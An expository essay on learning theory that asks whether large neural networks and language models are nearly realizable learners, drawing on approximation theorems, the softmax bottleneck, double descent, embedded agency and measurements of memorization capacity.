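# Scaling laws, overparameterization and whether large neural networks are approximately realizable learners

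## What is a realizable learner, and why might a large network be nearly one?

In learning theory, a learner's hypothesis class is the set of predictors that training selects from. Realizability is the assumption that this set includes the process that generates the data, and a learner that satisfies this assumption is called realizable. Otherwise the learner is misspecified, and no amount of data will lead it to the exact truth.

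A neural network's hypothesis class is the set of functions its architecture can express by varying its weights, the adjustable numbers inside it. In a language model, each setting of the weights gives a rule for turning the preceding text into probabilities for the next token (a word or a piece of one). Large models have billions of weights or more, so the class is huge, but it would still be bold to claim that it contains the exact process behind human writing. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, calls realizability "a clean mathematical starting point, not … a literal modeling claim". The harder question is whether a large enough network is so close to being a realizable learner that the difference doesn't matter.

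### A coin and a learner with two options

Suppose a coin lands heads 80% of the time, and a learner can only give heads a probability of 50% or 60%. The learner is misspecified because neither of the two hypotheses in its class is the true distribution. If the coin landed heads 60% of the time, the same learner would be realizable.

The standard score for probabilistic predictions is log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the learner gave to the side that came up. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. If the learner gives heads a probability of 60%, its loss is 0.511 nats when the coin lands heads (−ln 0.6) and 0.916 when it lands tails (−ln 0.4). The coin lands heads 80% of the time, so the long-run average loss, called the cross-entropy, is 0.8 × 0.511 + 0.2 × 0.916 = 0.592 nats per flip.

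Someone who knew the coin's bias would predict 80% and still pay 0.500 nats per flip, because the coin is random. That floor is the entropy of the coin, and no predictor gets under it in the long run. Whatever the learner pays above the floor is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, from the truth to the prediction. In nats per flip:

| Probability given to heads | Cross-entropy | Entropy | KL divergence |
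| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.693 | 0.500 | 0.193 |
| 60% | 0.592 | 0.500 | 0.092 |
| 80% (the truth) | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 |

The columns add up for any truth P and any prediction Q, and the proof is one line of algebra:

$$-\sum_x P(x)\ln Q(x) \;=\; \underbrace{-\sum_x P(x)\ln P(x)}_{\text{entropy } H(P)} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_x P(x)\ln\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}}_{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)}$$

The same identity holds for language models. *Unraveling Syntax* (2025) states it for whole strings of text, and *A Markov Categorical Framework for Language Modeling* (2025) states it for next-token prediction, where both terms become averages over contexts. The entropy term doesn't depend on the weights, so training can reduce the loss only by reducing the KL term. The KL term is never negative, and it reaches zero only when the model's probabilities match the true ones. Scaling-law researchers call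 the entropy term the irreducible loss and the KL term the reducible loss.

For models scored by log loss, *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models* (2026) defines realizability to mean that some setting of the weights achieves the lowest expected loss that any function could. The paper notes that in standard settings this is the same as a KL divergence of zero.

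The floor depends on what information the predictor has. With high-speed video of the thrower's hand, a predictor might do better than 80%, and the floor would then be lower than 0.500 nats. For text, the floor depends on how much of the preceding text the predictor sees. *Intrinsic Entropy of Context Length Scaling in LLMs* (2025) treats the best achievable loss as that of an ideal predictor with a limited context length. "The entropy of English" is therefore well defined only when the context length is specified.

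### Where the extra loss comes from

A trained model can miss the truth for different reasons, and only one of them concerns realizability. Statisticians traditionally traded off two kinds of error, one from the choice of hypothesis class and one from having finite data. Bottou and Bousquet, in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, added the error from imperfect optimization, which matters when computing time runs out before data does. Bottou writes the sum in his lecture slides like this:

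$$E(\tilde f_n)-E(f^*)=\underbrace{E(f^*_{\mathcal F})-E(f^*)}_{\text{approximation}}+\underbrace{E(f_n)-E(f^*_{\mathcal F})}_{\text{estimation}}+\underbrace{E(\tilde f_n)-E(f_n)}_{\text{optimization}}$$

Here E is the expected loss on fresh data, and f\* is the best predictor of any kind. The best predictor in the hypothesis class is f\*_F, while f_n is the predictor that best fits the n training examples and f̃_n is the one that training returned. Under log loss, E(f\*) is the entropy, so the left-hand side is the KL divergence.

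In the coin example, the approximation error is 0.092 nats because 60% is the best option the learner has. Suppose the learner sees ten flips. If five or fewer land heads, which happens in about one in thirty such samples, the 50% option fits the sample better and the learner picks it. Its loss is then 0.101 nats higher than with the 60% option, and this excess is estimation error. If seven of the ten land heads, the 60% option fits better, but a training procedure that starts at 50% and stops too early will stay there. The loss is again 0.101 nats higher, but this time the excess is optimization error.

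The two errors also have different remedies. *Laws of thermodynamics for exponential families* (2025) derives an exact split of this kind for exponential families, a class of distributions that includes the normal and the Poisson. In that split, a more expressive model lowers the approximation error and more data lowers the estimation error. More data does not reduce the approximation error of a fixed class. After a million flips, for example, the two-option learner will almost certainly have settled on 60%, and it will stay there. *Information-Geometric Decomposition of Generalization Error in Unsupervised Learning* (2026) makes the same point in terms of data compression, where KL divergence is the extra message length from encoding data with the wrong model. The choice of model class sets a minimum average message length, and finite-sample errors add to it.

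A learner is approximately realizable if some member of its class is within a small, stated distance of the truth, so this depends only on approximation error. If the two-option learner faces a coin that lands heads 61% of the time, it is still misspecified, but its approximation error is about 0.0002 nats per flip, which is negligible for most purposes. The optimistic view of large neural networks is that they too are misspecified by only a negligible amount.

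No trained network can do better than the best-in-class predictor, so by the formula, any trained network's KL divergence from the truth is an upper bound on the approximation error of its class. Showing that one trained model has a tiny KL divergence would therefore establish approximate realizability on that measure.

### Why an agent inside its world is not realizable

In the AI safety literature, the best-known case against assuming realizability comes from *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Demski and Garrabrant consider a Bayesian agent, which starts with a prior over possible environments and updates it on observations. Realizability is the assumption that the environment generating those observations has "at least *some* probability in the prior", however small. Game theorists call this property a "grain of truth"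 when it concerns a player's beliefs about the other players. Demski and Garrabrant regard it as much more demanding in games, because there the assumption can contradict itself.

Under this definition, the agent's list must contain a whole environment, including how that environment responds to the agent's actions. This is a stronger requirement than having a good model of a fixed body of text.

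Demski and Garrabrant explain the difficulty with two characters. Alexei plays a video game from outside it and can hold the entire game in his head, along with every other game he might be playing. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to affect, so a complete model of that world would have to include a complete model of Emmy. That alone would be as big as she is, leaving no room for anything else. She therefore cannot store even one fully accurate hypothesis, let alone a collection of them to test against the evidence.

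The standard theory of ideal agents describes Alexei. Its main example is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an agent that weighs every computable environment and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. AIXI is uncomputable. Demski and Garrabrant object that the theory defines intelligence only by making the agent much bigger than the world it has to learn about.

Bayesian learning can still be useful without realizability, which Demski and Garrabrant don't dispute. A Bayesian's accumulated log loss exceeds that of any one hypothesis by at most the negative logarithm of that hypothesis's prior probability. If the two-option learner gives each option a prior of one half, its total loss will never exceed the better option's by more than ln 2, or 0.69 nats, for any coin and any number of flips. This guarantee only covers how well the learner predicts compared with its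 available options. Demski and Garrabrant list several other things that can go wrong for a misspecified learner, including problems with calibration and causal inference.

They raise a fairly obvious objection to their own size argument. An agent smaller than the world could still know the right laws of physics and the right starting conditions, since those may be short to write down, but it couldn't work out most of what follows from them. Such an agent doesn't have the truth among its hypotheses in the sense that matters for a network, whose hypothesis class consists of the predictions it can actually produce. It doesn't in the usual Bayesian sense either, because there an agent that holds a hypothesis also knows its consequences.

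Vanessa Kosoy, who developed a framework called infra-Bayesianism with Alex Appel, reaches the same conclusion by considering computational limits. She explains on the podcast AXRP that an agent has to work with all of its hypotheses, so each must take less computation than the agent itself, and "the agent just is too big to fit into its own hypothesis space". Similarly, a neural network of fixed size does a bounded amount of arithmetic on each prediction. If the true probabilities can't be computed with that much arithmetic, they aren't in the network's hypothesis class. Kosoy responds by changing what a hypothesis is. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can be a set of probability distributions, which specifies some features of the world (for example, that every even-numbered bit in a sequence is zero) and leaves the rest open.

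These arguments are strong against exact realizability, but they don't measure the distance between the truth and the best available approximation. A defender of large networks can accept all of them and reply that the distance is tiny. Demski and Garrabrant anticipate this reply, granting that AIXI may be informative about agents with an "approximately-good-enough hypothesis space", but they hold that embedded agents face further problems that are "different in kind". Whether they're right about that depends on what the approximation has to be good enough for.

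### The argument that large networks come close

The opposing view draws on a familiar picture in reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from reward. As *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) describes it, the environment has a bounded capacity but the agent can be scaled up, so the agent can in principle outgrow the environment and have more capacity than the solution needs. Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton reject this picture. Their big world hypothesis holds that in many problems the agent is orders of magnitude smaller than its environment. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) contrasts their hypothesis with the more optimistic platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that bigger models are more likely to converge on a single optimal representation, if one exists. According to that paper, much recent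 research implicitly takes the optimistic side.

For neural networks, the optimistic case runs as follows.

1. A large enough neural network can approximate any function as closely as anyone likes.
2. Scaling a network up therefore shrinks its approximation error.
3. The measured loss of the largest networks is already close to the entropy of their data.
4. So the best predictor in the class is very close to the true distribution, and realizability nearly holds.

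The opening premise rests on universal approximation theorems. The classical ones cover continuous functions on a bounded region, which is narrower than "any function" but probably broad enough to be interesting. As Zhao points out, they guarantee that a sufficiently wide network exists for each target and tolerance, but they don't provide one width that works for all targets. This is their main limitation, because it means they can't be used to determine how close a particular network comes to its target. The premise about scaling is plausible as a claim about direction, since a class that gains members without losing any can only get closer to the truth, but it doesn't specify how close either.

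The argument therefore depends mostly on the premise about measured loss. If that premise is true, the upper bound from the loss decomposition is almost enough to establish the conclusion, and the other two premises mainly explain why we might have expected it.

The best evidence that a large network is nearly a realizable learner comes from small images. In *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020) trained transformers (the architecture behind current language models) of many sizes and fitted the loss with a constant plus a term that shrinks as a power of model size. For photographs reduced to 8×8 pixels, the fit was 3.12 + (N/80)^−0.24 nats per token, where N is the number of weights. At a billion weights, the shrinking term is about 0.02 nats per token. Each image has 192 tokens, so the model's loss is about 4 nats per image above the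 fitted constant, out of a total of roughly 600. Henighan and colleagues concluded that billion-parameter models may be "nearly perfect models of this data distribution".

The result is impressive, but two things limit how far it supports the argument. First, they could not get a meaningful estimate of the entropy of natural language, the case most people care about, even with data from the largest language models of 2020. Second, reading the fitted constant as entropy requires assuming, as they openly state, that an infinitely large transformer could model the data exactly. Their measurement of how far finite networks are from the truth depends on this assumption, so the fit will not persuade someone who doubts it.

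*On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (2019) gives a construction in which the data cannot reveal whether a learner is realizable. The hypothesis class contains a single function, which gives every input a value of one half. In one case, the labels are fair coin flips, independent of the inputs. In the other, each label follows from its input by a fixed rule that was drawn at random from all possible rules. If there are so many possible inputs that none appears twice, data from the two cases look the same. The learner's log loss is 0.693 nats per label in both. All of that loss is entropy in the coin-flip case, where the learner is exactly realizable, but it is all approximation error in the fixed-rule case, where the entropy is zero.

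The example is adversarial, and real data aren't lookup tables filled in at random, but it shows that realizability cannot in general be verified from data. If a bigger network gets a lower loss on fresh data, the smaller one was not at the floor. If the bigger network does no better, both may have reached the floor. But there may also be a pattern left that neither can represent, or one that they could represent but didn't learn because there was too little data or the optimization fell short.

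### What "nearly" could mean

Even if the measured loss is close to the entropy, we still have to specify what the network gets nearly right, and on which inputs. It could be nearly right in at least three senses, which are on average, on every input, or about the world behind the data, and one can be true when another is false.

The KL divergence measured in training is an average over the data distribution. An average gap of 0.02 nats per token could mean a gap of 0.02 nats on every token, or a perfect match on 999 tokens in a thousand and a gap of 20 nats on the remaining one. Similarly, Zhao points out that an approximation with low average squared error can behave badly in regions of negligible probability.

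Closeness on every input is a much stronger condition. *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) uses it to relax realizability, assuming that some function in the class is within a tolerance κ of the true probability at every input. Its guarantee holds only when κ is no larger than the learner's target accuracy.

A network may be able to approximate a target closely on most inputs but not on every input, however large it is. *Deep lifts* (2026), a paper on why networks generalize, gives the example of a target that jumps from one value to another across a straight boundary. A network built from ReLU units (which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through) computes a continuous function, so near the boundary it has to pass through the values in between, and somewhere its error is at least half the jump. Making the network larger doesn't reduce that worst-case error, but a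 network with only a couple of units and large enough weights can confine the error to a very thin strip. *Deep lifts* therefore states its condition with two numbers, a precision and the share of inputs on which the network achieves it.

A learner can match its data perfectly and still be wrong about what produced them. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (2026) shows this when defining its terms. For a given true labelling rule and distribution of inputs, the class may contain a hypothesis that has zero error but isn't the true rule, because the two can disagree on inputs that never occur. To avoid this complication, the chapter uses a stronger definition of realizability, which requires the class to contain every rule that might be the true one, whatever the distribution of inputs.

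The definition in *Embedded Agency* is also demanding in this way, because an agent's actions help determine which inputs it receives next. A predictor with zero error on past inputs might take an action that leads to inputs on which it and the true rule disagree. Loss curves measure average loss over a fixed data distribution, so someone could accept that evidence, agree that a network is nearly realizable as a model of its training text, and still side with Demski and Garrabrant about the same network once it starts to act.

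## What do universal approximation theorems promise a network of fixed size?

The optimistic case for large networks starts from the premise that a big enough network can approximate any function. Its best-known support is a pair of theorems from around 1990. Cybenko (1989), in *Approximation by Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, and Hornik (1991), in *Approximation Capabilities of Multilayer Feedforward Networks*, studied networks with one hidden layer, which compute sums of the form

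$$G(x)=\sum_{j=1}^{m} a_j\,\sigma(w_j\cdot x+b_j).$$

Each term is one hidden unit. It takes a weighted sum of the inputs, adds an offset and applies a fixed activation function σ to the result. The network's width, m, is the number of hidden units.

Cybenko's theorem covers any continuous σ that tends to 0 for very negative inputs and to 1 for very positive ones. For any continuous function f on the unit cube and any tolerance ε above zero, some width m and some choice of weights give a network within ε of f at every point of the cube. Hornik showed that σ only needs to be continuous, bounded and not constant, and that the result holds on any closed and bounded set of inputs. He also proved a version that allows targets with jumps and averages the error over a distribution of inputs. In that version the network is chosen for a given distribution and may do badly under another one.

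In symbols, with F_m for the set of functions that a network of width m can compute:

$$\forall f\;\;\forall \varepsilon>0\;\;\exists m\;\;\exists\, G\in\mathcal F_m:\quad \sup_x |f(x)-G(x)|<\varepsilon$$

In a universal approximation theorem, the width is chosen after the target function and the tolerance, so it may depend on both. Citing the theorem as a fact about one particular network amounts to claiming that a single width m works for every target and tolerance, which is false.

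A network of fixed size cannot approximate every continuous function closely. For example, let σ output 0 for inputs below 0, 1 for inputs above 1, and the input itself in between. A network with one input and ten such units computes a piecewise linear function with at most 20 bends, two per unit. Let the target be a zigzag between 0 and 1 with 22 straight stretches. Any function that stays within less than one half of this target must change direction at least 21 times, which takes at least 21 bends. The ten-unit network is therefore off by at least one half somewhere, so its worst error is no smaller than that of a constant output of one half. A network with 22 units, one per stretch, can reproduce this zigzag exactly, but it too is off by at least one half somewhere on a zigzag with 46 stretches.

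Hornik defines one class of functions for each width and proves his theorems about the union of these classes over all widths. Any network that can be built has a fixed width, so its hypothesis class is only one of the classes in the union. Even the union need not contain the target function, because the theorems guarantee only that it contains functions arbitrarily close to the target. Cybenko remarks that demanding exact representation "is asking for too much".

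Cybenko suspected "quite strongly" that most approximation problems would need "astronomical numbers of terms", and therefore very wide networks.

### How quickly the error falls with size

Whether scale helps depends on how quickly the error shrinks as the network grows. Barron (1993), in *Universal Approximation Bounds for Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, found a large class of functions for which it shrinks fast. Write a function as a mixture of waves, multiply the strength of each wave by its frequency, and add up the results. Barron calls the total C_f, and it is small for functions that don't oscillate much. If the inputs lie in a ball of radius r, some network with m units has a mean squared error of at most

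$$\frac{(2rC_f)^2}{m}.$$

The number of inputs, d, doesn't appear in the exponent. Barron explains this by writing such a function as an average over infinitely many sigmoid units. Averaging m units drawn at random from the right distribution gives a squared error that falls as 1/m, as for any sample average.

For the bell-shaped function exp(−|x|²/2) with 100 inputs, Barron shows that C_f is at most √100 = 10. The bound on squared error over the unit ball is then 400/m, which halves when the number of units m doubles. Reducing the bound to 0.001 takes 400,000 units, or about 41 million weights. The function varies only between 0.61 and 1 on the unit ball, so a constant guess of 0.8 already has a squared error of at most 0.04.

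Now suppose that all we know about a function of d inputs is that its derivatives up to order s are well behaved. Barron gives the best rate for traditional methods, such as polynomials and splines: with W parameters, the error is of order W^(−s/d), so the squared error is of order W^(−2s/d). He notes that results for sigmoid networks on these classes suffer from the same dependence on dimension. Setting all constants to 1, the rates compare as follows:

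| Target | Squared error | Growth in parameters that halves it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bounded C_f, any fixed d | W^(−1) | 2 times |
| s = 2, d = 2 | W^(−2) | 1.4 times |
| s = 2, d = 100 | W^(−0.04) | 34 million times |

For the function with 100 inputs and s = 2, a squared error of 0.001 would take about 10^75 parameters. Adding parameters would always reduce the error, but by too little to notice.

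So how much scale shrinks approximation error depends on the target function. Barron shows that sums, products and many compositions of functions with moderate C_f also have moderate C_f, and he suggests that functions in science and engineering often arise this way. He also warns that C_f can grow exponentially with the number of inputs, in which case the 1/m rate guarantees little. As far as I can tell from theory alone, C_f for next-token prediction could be moderate or exponentially large.

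Measurements are more informative than these theorems. In the fit by Henighan and colleagues for 8×8 photographs, halving the part of the loss above the fitted constant takes about 18 times as many weights. This is far slower than Barron's rate, but still much closer to it than to the worst-case rate.

### Transformers

Yun, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2019), in *Are Transformers universal approximators of sequence-to-sequence functions?*, proved the corresponding theorem for transformers, which process a sequence of vectors, one per token. They keep every layer narrow, with two attention heads of size 1 and four hidden units, and let the number of layers grow. For any continuous function on a bounded set of input sequences and any tolerance, some number of layers is enough to approximate the function within that tolerance.

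The construction by Yun and colleagues is close to a lookup table. Feed-forward layers round each input to a grid of small cubes. Attention layers, which let tokens exchange information, then give each token a code that identifies the whole rounded sequence. More feed-forward layers map each code to the right output. With L tokens of d numbers each and cubes of side δ, the construction needs on the order of L(1/δ)^(dL) layers. For ten tokens of a single number each and cubes of side 0.1, that is about a hundred billion layers. Yun and colleagues show that this exponential growth is unavoidable in the worst case, because a function that is merely continuous can take nearly unrelated values in different cubes, and the network has to store them all.

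Closeness here means an average over the volume of the input region. Text uses a finite vocabulary, and the finitely many inputs it can produce take up no volume, so the theorem as stated doesn't directly cover them. This can probably be fixed, but the number of layers is a bigger problem.

For discrete inputs, a counting argument shows that a fixed network can represent only a tiny fraction of possible functions. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) gives the argument in a general form. A model with a finite description can match only finitely many functions, and there are far more functions than descriptions. For example, a network with a billion 16-bit weights has at most 2^(16 billion) settings. A vocabulary of 200,000 tokens has 40 billion ordered pairs, so there are 2^(40 billion) yes/no rules about pairs of tokens. Almost all of these rules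 are outside the network's hypothesis class. They are also arbitrary tables that nobody would want to learn, so although the count proves that a fixed network can't represent every function, we learn little about language from it.

### The output layer

The output layer of a standard language model restricts the probabilities it can assign, however powerful the earlier layers are. The model turns the context into a vector h of some width k, and holds a vector w of the same width for each token in the vocabulary. The score of a token is the dot product h·w, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2017) derives the resulting restriction.

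Suppose k = 1 and there are three tokens. In one context the true probabilities are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and in another they are 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. The log of the ratio between two tokens' probabilities is h times the difference between their w values. In the first context the second and third tokens are equally likely and h can't be zero, so they must have the same w. But then they are equally likely in every context, so the model can't match the second context. With k = 2, it can match both contexts.

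In general, the log-probability vectors of such a model all lie in a subspace of dimension at most k + 1. Yang and colleagues put the true log-probabilities in a matrix with a row for each context and a column for each token. If the rank of this matrix (the number of linearly independent rows) is greater than k + 1, the model gets at least one context wrong, whatever its weights. When they wrote, k was typically in the hundreds and vocabularies reached about 100,000 tokens. In today's large models, k is in the thousands, still much smaller than the vocabulary size.

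Yang and colleagues call the high rank of natural language a hypothesis, since nobody knows the true probabilities. As evidence, they found that mixing several softmax distributions, which removes the rank limit, improved prediction. On the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of news text, it lowered perplexity (the exponential of the loss) from 57.3 to 54.4 with slightly fewer parameters, a reduction in loss of about 0.05 nats per token. However, a different output layer can help for reasons other than rank.

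The bottleneck is a strong objection to exact realizability but a weak one to approximate realizability, because rank doesn't measure how far a matrix is from one of lower rank. Adding tiny random numbers to the entries of a rank-one matrix usually gives it full rank, but a rank-one model would still predict it almost perfectly.

### Close probabilities and large divergences

Universal approximation theorems bound the difference between function values, whereas language models pay in log loss. Suppose the true probability of a token is 0.01, with the rest on one other token. All three models below are within 0.01 of the true probabilities:

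| Model's probability for the rare token | KL divergence in nats |
| --- | --- |
| 0.02 | 0.003 |
| 10^(−9) | 0.15 |
| 10^(−100) | 2.2 |

The divergence grows without limit as the model's probability goes to zero, so no tolerance on probabilities guarantees a small KL divergence.

One fix is to approximate the log-probabilities instead. If every score is within ε of the true log-probability, the softmax output has a KL divergence of at most 2ε from the true distribution. This works when the log-probabilities are bounded, which means the true distribution must give every token at least some minimum probability in every context. Yang and colleagues make a similar assumption, that all true probabilities are above zero, to allow for errors and flexibility in language. This is reasonable for human writing but less so for computer output, where some continuations never occur.

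### Arithmetic per token, and whether reasoning helps

In the transformer theorem, depth can grow, but a deployed model has a fixed number of layers. A model with a billion weights that uses each weight once per token does about two billion multiplications and additions per token, plus some work that grows with context length.

A line of text might give a 600-digit product of two primes, followed by the smaller prime. The line is easy to write, because the writer can choose the primes first. To predict the smaller prime, a reader has to factor the product, and nobody knows how to do that in a practical amount of time on ordinary computers. The product determines the smaller prime, so the entropy of its digits given the product is zero. A network that can only guess has a loss of about 2.3 nats (ln 10) per digit, and as far as anyone knows, all of it is approximation error. This case is harder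 to dismiss than an arbitrary table because the rule behind the digits is short.

Models can now write out intermediate steps and call tools before they answer, which lets them solve many problems that they couldn't solve in a single pass. After writing 10,000 tokens, the billion-weight model has done 10,000 times as much arithmetic as in one pass. If it has to factor a 12-digit product, the smaller factor is below a million, so it can run a short program that tries every candidate almost instantly.

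The network still can't compute the 600-digit product, though, because its larger budget is also finite. The proof that transformers are Turing complete, meaning able to carry out any computation, doesn't change this. As Yun and colleagues note, the proof needs infinitely precise numbers, and the property fails at finite precision.

Mohsin and colleagues use the halting problem, the question of whether a given program ever stops, to show that errors remain even with an unlimited budget. Any computable predictor gets infinitely many cases of this problem wrong. If it got only finitely many wrong, adding a table of corrections would produce a program that solves the halting problem, which Turing proved impossible. Adding tools doesn't remove this limit, because a model combined with ordinary software is still a computable predictor. But infinitely many errors can have a very small total probability,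 so the average loss can still be tiny.

Another theorem in the same paper doesn't support the conclusion that Mohsin and colleagues draw from it, that hallucination-free language models are mathematically impossible. For any list of models that a program can generate, they construct a true answer function that differs from each model on at least one input. They do this by flipping the models' own answers. This shows that for every such list there is some truth that each model gets wrong somewhere, but it gives no reason to think that this is the truth we care about. People make the opposite mistake with Cybenko's theorem when they take it to show that a network of fixed size can approximate any continuous function, when it shows only that some large enough network can.

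Reasoning and tools relax the limit on compute per token by replacing the network with a larger system that has its own hypothesis class. Pretraining loss measures the network's predictions in one pass per token, with no reasoning written out first. When a model reasons before answering, the probability of an answer is a sum over every chain of reasoning it might have written. A loss curve for the bare network therefore doesn't measure how close the larger system is to the truth. Sampling answers from the larger system is easy, but computing its log loss exactly is usually infeasible.

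### What a network can represent and what it can learn

Even when good weights exist, training has to find them from a finite sample. Barron adds the two kinds of error together. For a network of m units trained on n examples, the total squared error is at most a constant times

$$\frac{C_f^2}{m}+\frac{m\,d}{n}\log n.$$

For the bell-shaped function with 100 inputs, some setting of the weights in a network of 400,000 units brings the squared error below 0.001. But with a billion training examples, the second term of the bound is about 0.8, which is too large to be a useful guarantee for a function that varies by less than 0.4. Reducing that term to 0.001 at the same width takes about a trillion examples. These are upper bounds, and large networks often do much better in practice than such bounds suggest, but they show that proving a network can represent a function doesn't prove that it will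 learn the function from data.

Barron also gave no efficient way to find the weights. He could reduce the search to one unit at a time, but knew of no algorithm that provably gives accurate estimates in time polynomial in the number of inputs.

Some of the gap comes from the data, and no algorithm can close that part. For example, a function of ten inputs might be zero everywhere except for a bump inside one cube of side 0.1. A small network can represent the bump wherever it is, but the bump could be in any of ten billion such cubes. If a learner sees a million random points, the chance that any of them lands in the right cube is about one in ten thousand. Philipp Grohs and Felix Voigtlaender have proved a general version of this "theory-to-practice gap". For classes of functions that networks approximate well, algorithms that see only sampled values cannot in general match the networks'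 approximation rates.

Mohsin and colleagues make a related point about arbitrary facts, such as specific dates. Other facts don't help predict them, so a learner has to have seen each one. Even a network with ample capacity to store a date will have to guess it if the date isn't in its training data.

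## Do large language models have more parameters than their data requires?

A network is overparameterized when it has enough capacity to fit its training sample exactly, including the noise. This depends on the data as well as the network, since a network that can memorize fifty thousand photographs may be far too small to memorize a library. Large language models aren't overparameterized, although large neural networks have a reputation for being so. Even if they were, approximate realizability wouldn't follow, because enough capacity to fit every training example doesn't guarantee enough to represent the rule behind them.

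### Networks that fit noise

Neural networks' reputation for being overparameterized owes a lot to an experiment in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016). Zhang, Bengio and colleagues assigned random labels to the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. An image network with 1.65 million weights learned every label, but its accuracy on test images was 9.78%, about chance. Trained the same way on the true labels, it scored 100% on the training images and 85.75% on the test images. On ImageNet, with 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, a larger network fitted 95.2% of the random labels.

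Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer ReLU network with only 2n + d weights can produce any chosen outputs on n distinct inputs of d numbers each. The proof orders the inputs along a single direction and places the bend of one unit just before each input. The first input then activates only the first unit, the second activates the first two, and so on, so the output weights can be solved for one at a time. For the CIFAR-10 images this comes to about 102,000 weights, and the network in the experiment had 16 times as many.

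The traditional explanation for why a trained model does well on new data is that its hypothesis class is simple. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains why the random-label experiment undermines this view. A simple class would have failed to fit random labels, but these networks fitted them almost perfectly. Their success on real labels must therefore depend on which function training finds among the many that fit the data.

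### Why an exact fit is weak evidence about the truth

Zhang and colleagues distinguish what a network can express on a finite sample from what it can express over all possible inputs. Realizability concerns the second, and a network can fit a sample perfectly even if no setting of its weights matches the true function. The ten-unit network that couldn't follow a zigzag with 22 straight stretches can still pass exactly through any ten points on it, because one unit can supply a constant and each of the other nine can supply the rise or fall between two neighbouring points. Its training error is then zero, although no setting of its weights comes close to the zigzag everywhere.

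A learner can also represent the true distribution without reaching zero loss on its training data. Someone who knows a coin's exact bias could reach zero loss on past flips only by memorizing them. Text is unpredictable in the same way, so a training loss near zero would be a sign of memorization.

With random labels, each class has a true probability of 10%, whatever the image. The network can easily represent this distribution, so it is realizable. Its entropy is ln 10, or about 2.3 nats per label, but a network that has memorized the labels can push its training loss almost to zero. We therefore have to use loss on fresh data, rather than training loss, to measure how close an overparameterized network is to the true distribution.

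### Double descent

Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) showed in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* that test error can fall, rise and then fall again as a model gains parameters. Textbooks had predicted only the first fall and the rise, which begins when the model starts fitting noise. In one experiment, the researchers fitted 10,000 images of handwritten digits with models that combine random features, each with one adjustable coefficient. The error peaked at 10,000 features, where an exact fit first becomes possible, and the model there was useless as a classifier. With more features, the error fell below its earlier minimum. They named this curve "double descent" and the location of the peak the "interpolation threshold".

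Their explanation is that a model at the threshold has essentially one way to fit the data, and that fit is contorted. A bigger model has many ways to fit the data, and the fitting procedure selects the one with the smallest coefficients, which tends to be smoother. When they fitted ten data points, increasing the number of features from 40 to 4,000 reduced the scaled size of the coefficients from about 695 to 159.

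*Deep Double Descent* (Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues, 2019) found the same pattern in modern image networks and in small transformers trained to translate. It measured capacity as the largest number of examples that a training procedure can fit almost perfectly, so training for longer raises capacity. Near the threshold, extra data can worsen performance. Some of the translation models had a higher test loss when trained on 4.5 times as many sentences.

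Bigger networks may do better in the second descent because training picks a better function among those that fit the data. This can happen whether or not the truth is in the class, so the second descent doesn't show that bigger networks are closing in on the truth. The peak offers even less support for realizability. Nakkiran and colleagues suggest that it arises because a model that can barely fit its data is very sensitive to noise or misspecification. In linear models, theory predicts a peak even with noiseless labels if the model family doesn't match the structure of the truth. Nakkiran and colleagues also saw peaks in image networks without added label noise, which is consistent with misspecification but doesn't prove it.

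Later work has made double descent look less special. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) points out that linear models show it too. *A Rigorous, Tractable Measure of Model Complexity* (2026) found that the second descent in an experiment with handwritten digits may be an artifact of initializing small and large networks differently. On CIFAR-10, however, double descent appeared even when networks of all sizes were initialized the same way.

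Double descent generally doesn't appear in scaling studies of language models. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) suggests that standard training practices such as early stopping may be the reason. A simpler explanation, at least for today's large models, is that they have far too few parameters to fit their training data exactly. Belkin and colleagues had earlier argued similarly about ImageNet. They estimated that fitting it exactly might take a billion parameters, more than many networks of the time had, and concluded that the classical picture suited it better.

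### How much text a language model can store

Answering this requires comparing the information in the data with the information the weights can hold. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured how much the weights can hold. They trained small GPT-style models on random strings of 64 tokens, drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token carries 11 bits and there are no patterns to learn, so any improvement over random guessing on the training strings is memorization. As they added strings, the number of memorized bits rose and then levelled off, at about 25 million bits for a model with 6.9 million parameters, equivalent to roughly 36,000 strings.

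The plateau grew in proportion to model size. Morris and colleagues estimate a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter, with averages of 3.51 for 16-bit weights and 3.83 for 32-bit weights. These are lower bounds on what the networks could store, since training may not find the best weights.

Their example of a modern language model has 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, about 1,900 tokens for each parameter. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could memorize 3.6 gigabytes. They put the training text at about 7 terabytes, nearly 2,000 times as much. That is presumably a compressed size, since it works out to 3.7 bits per token.

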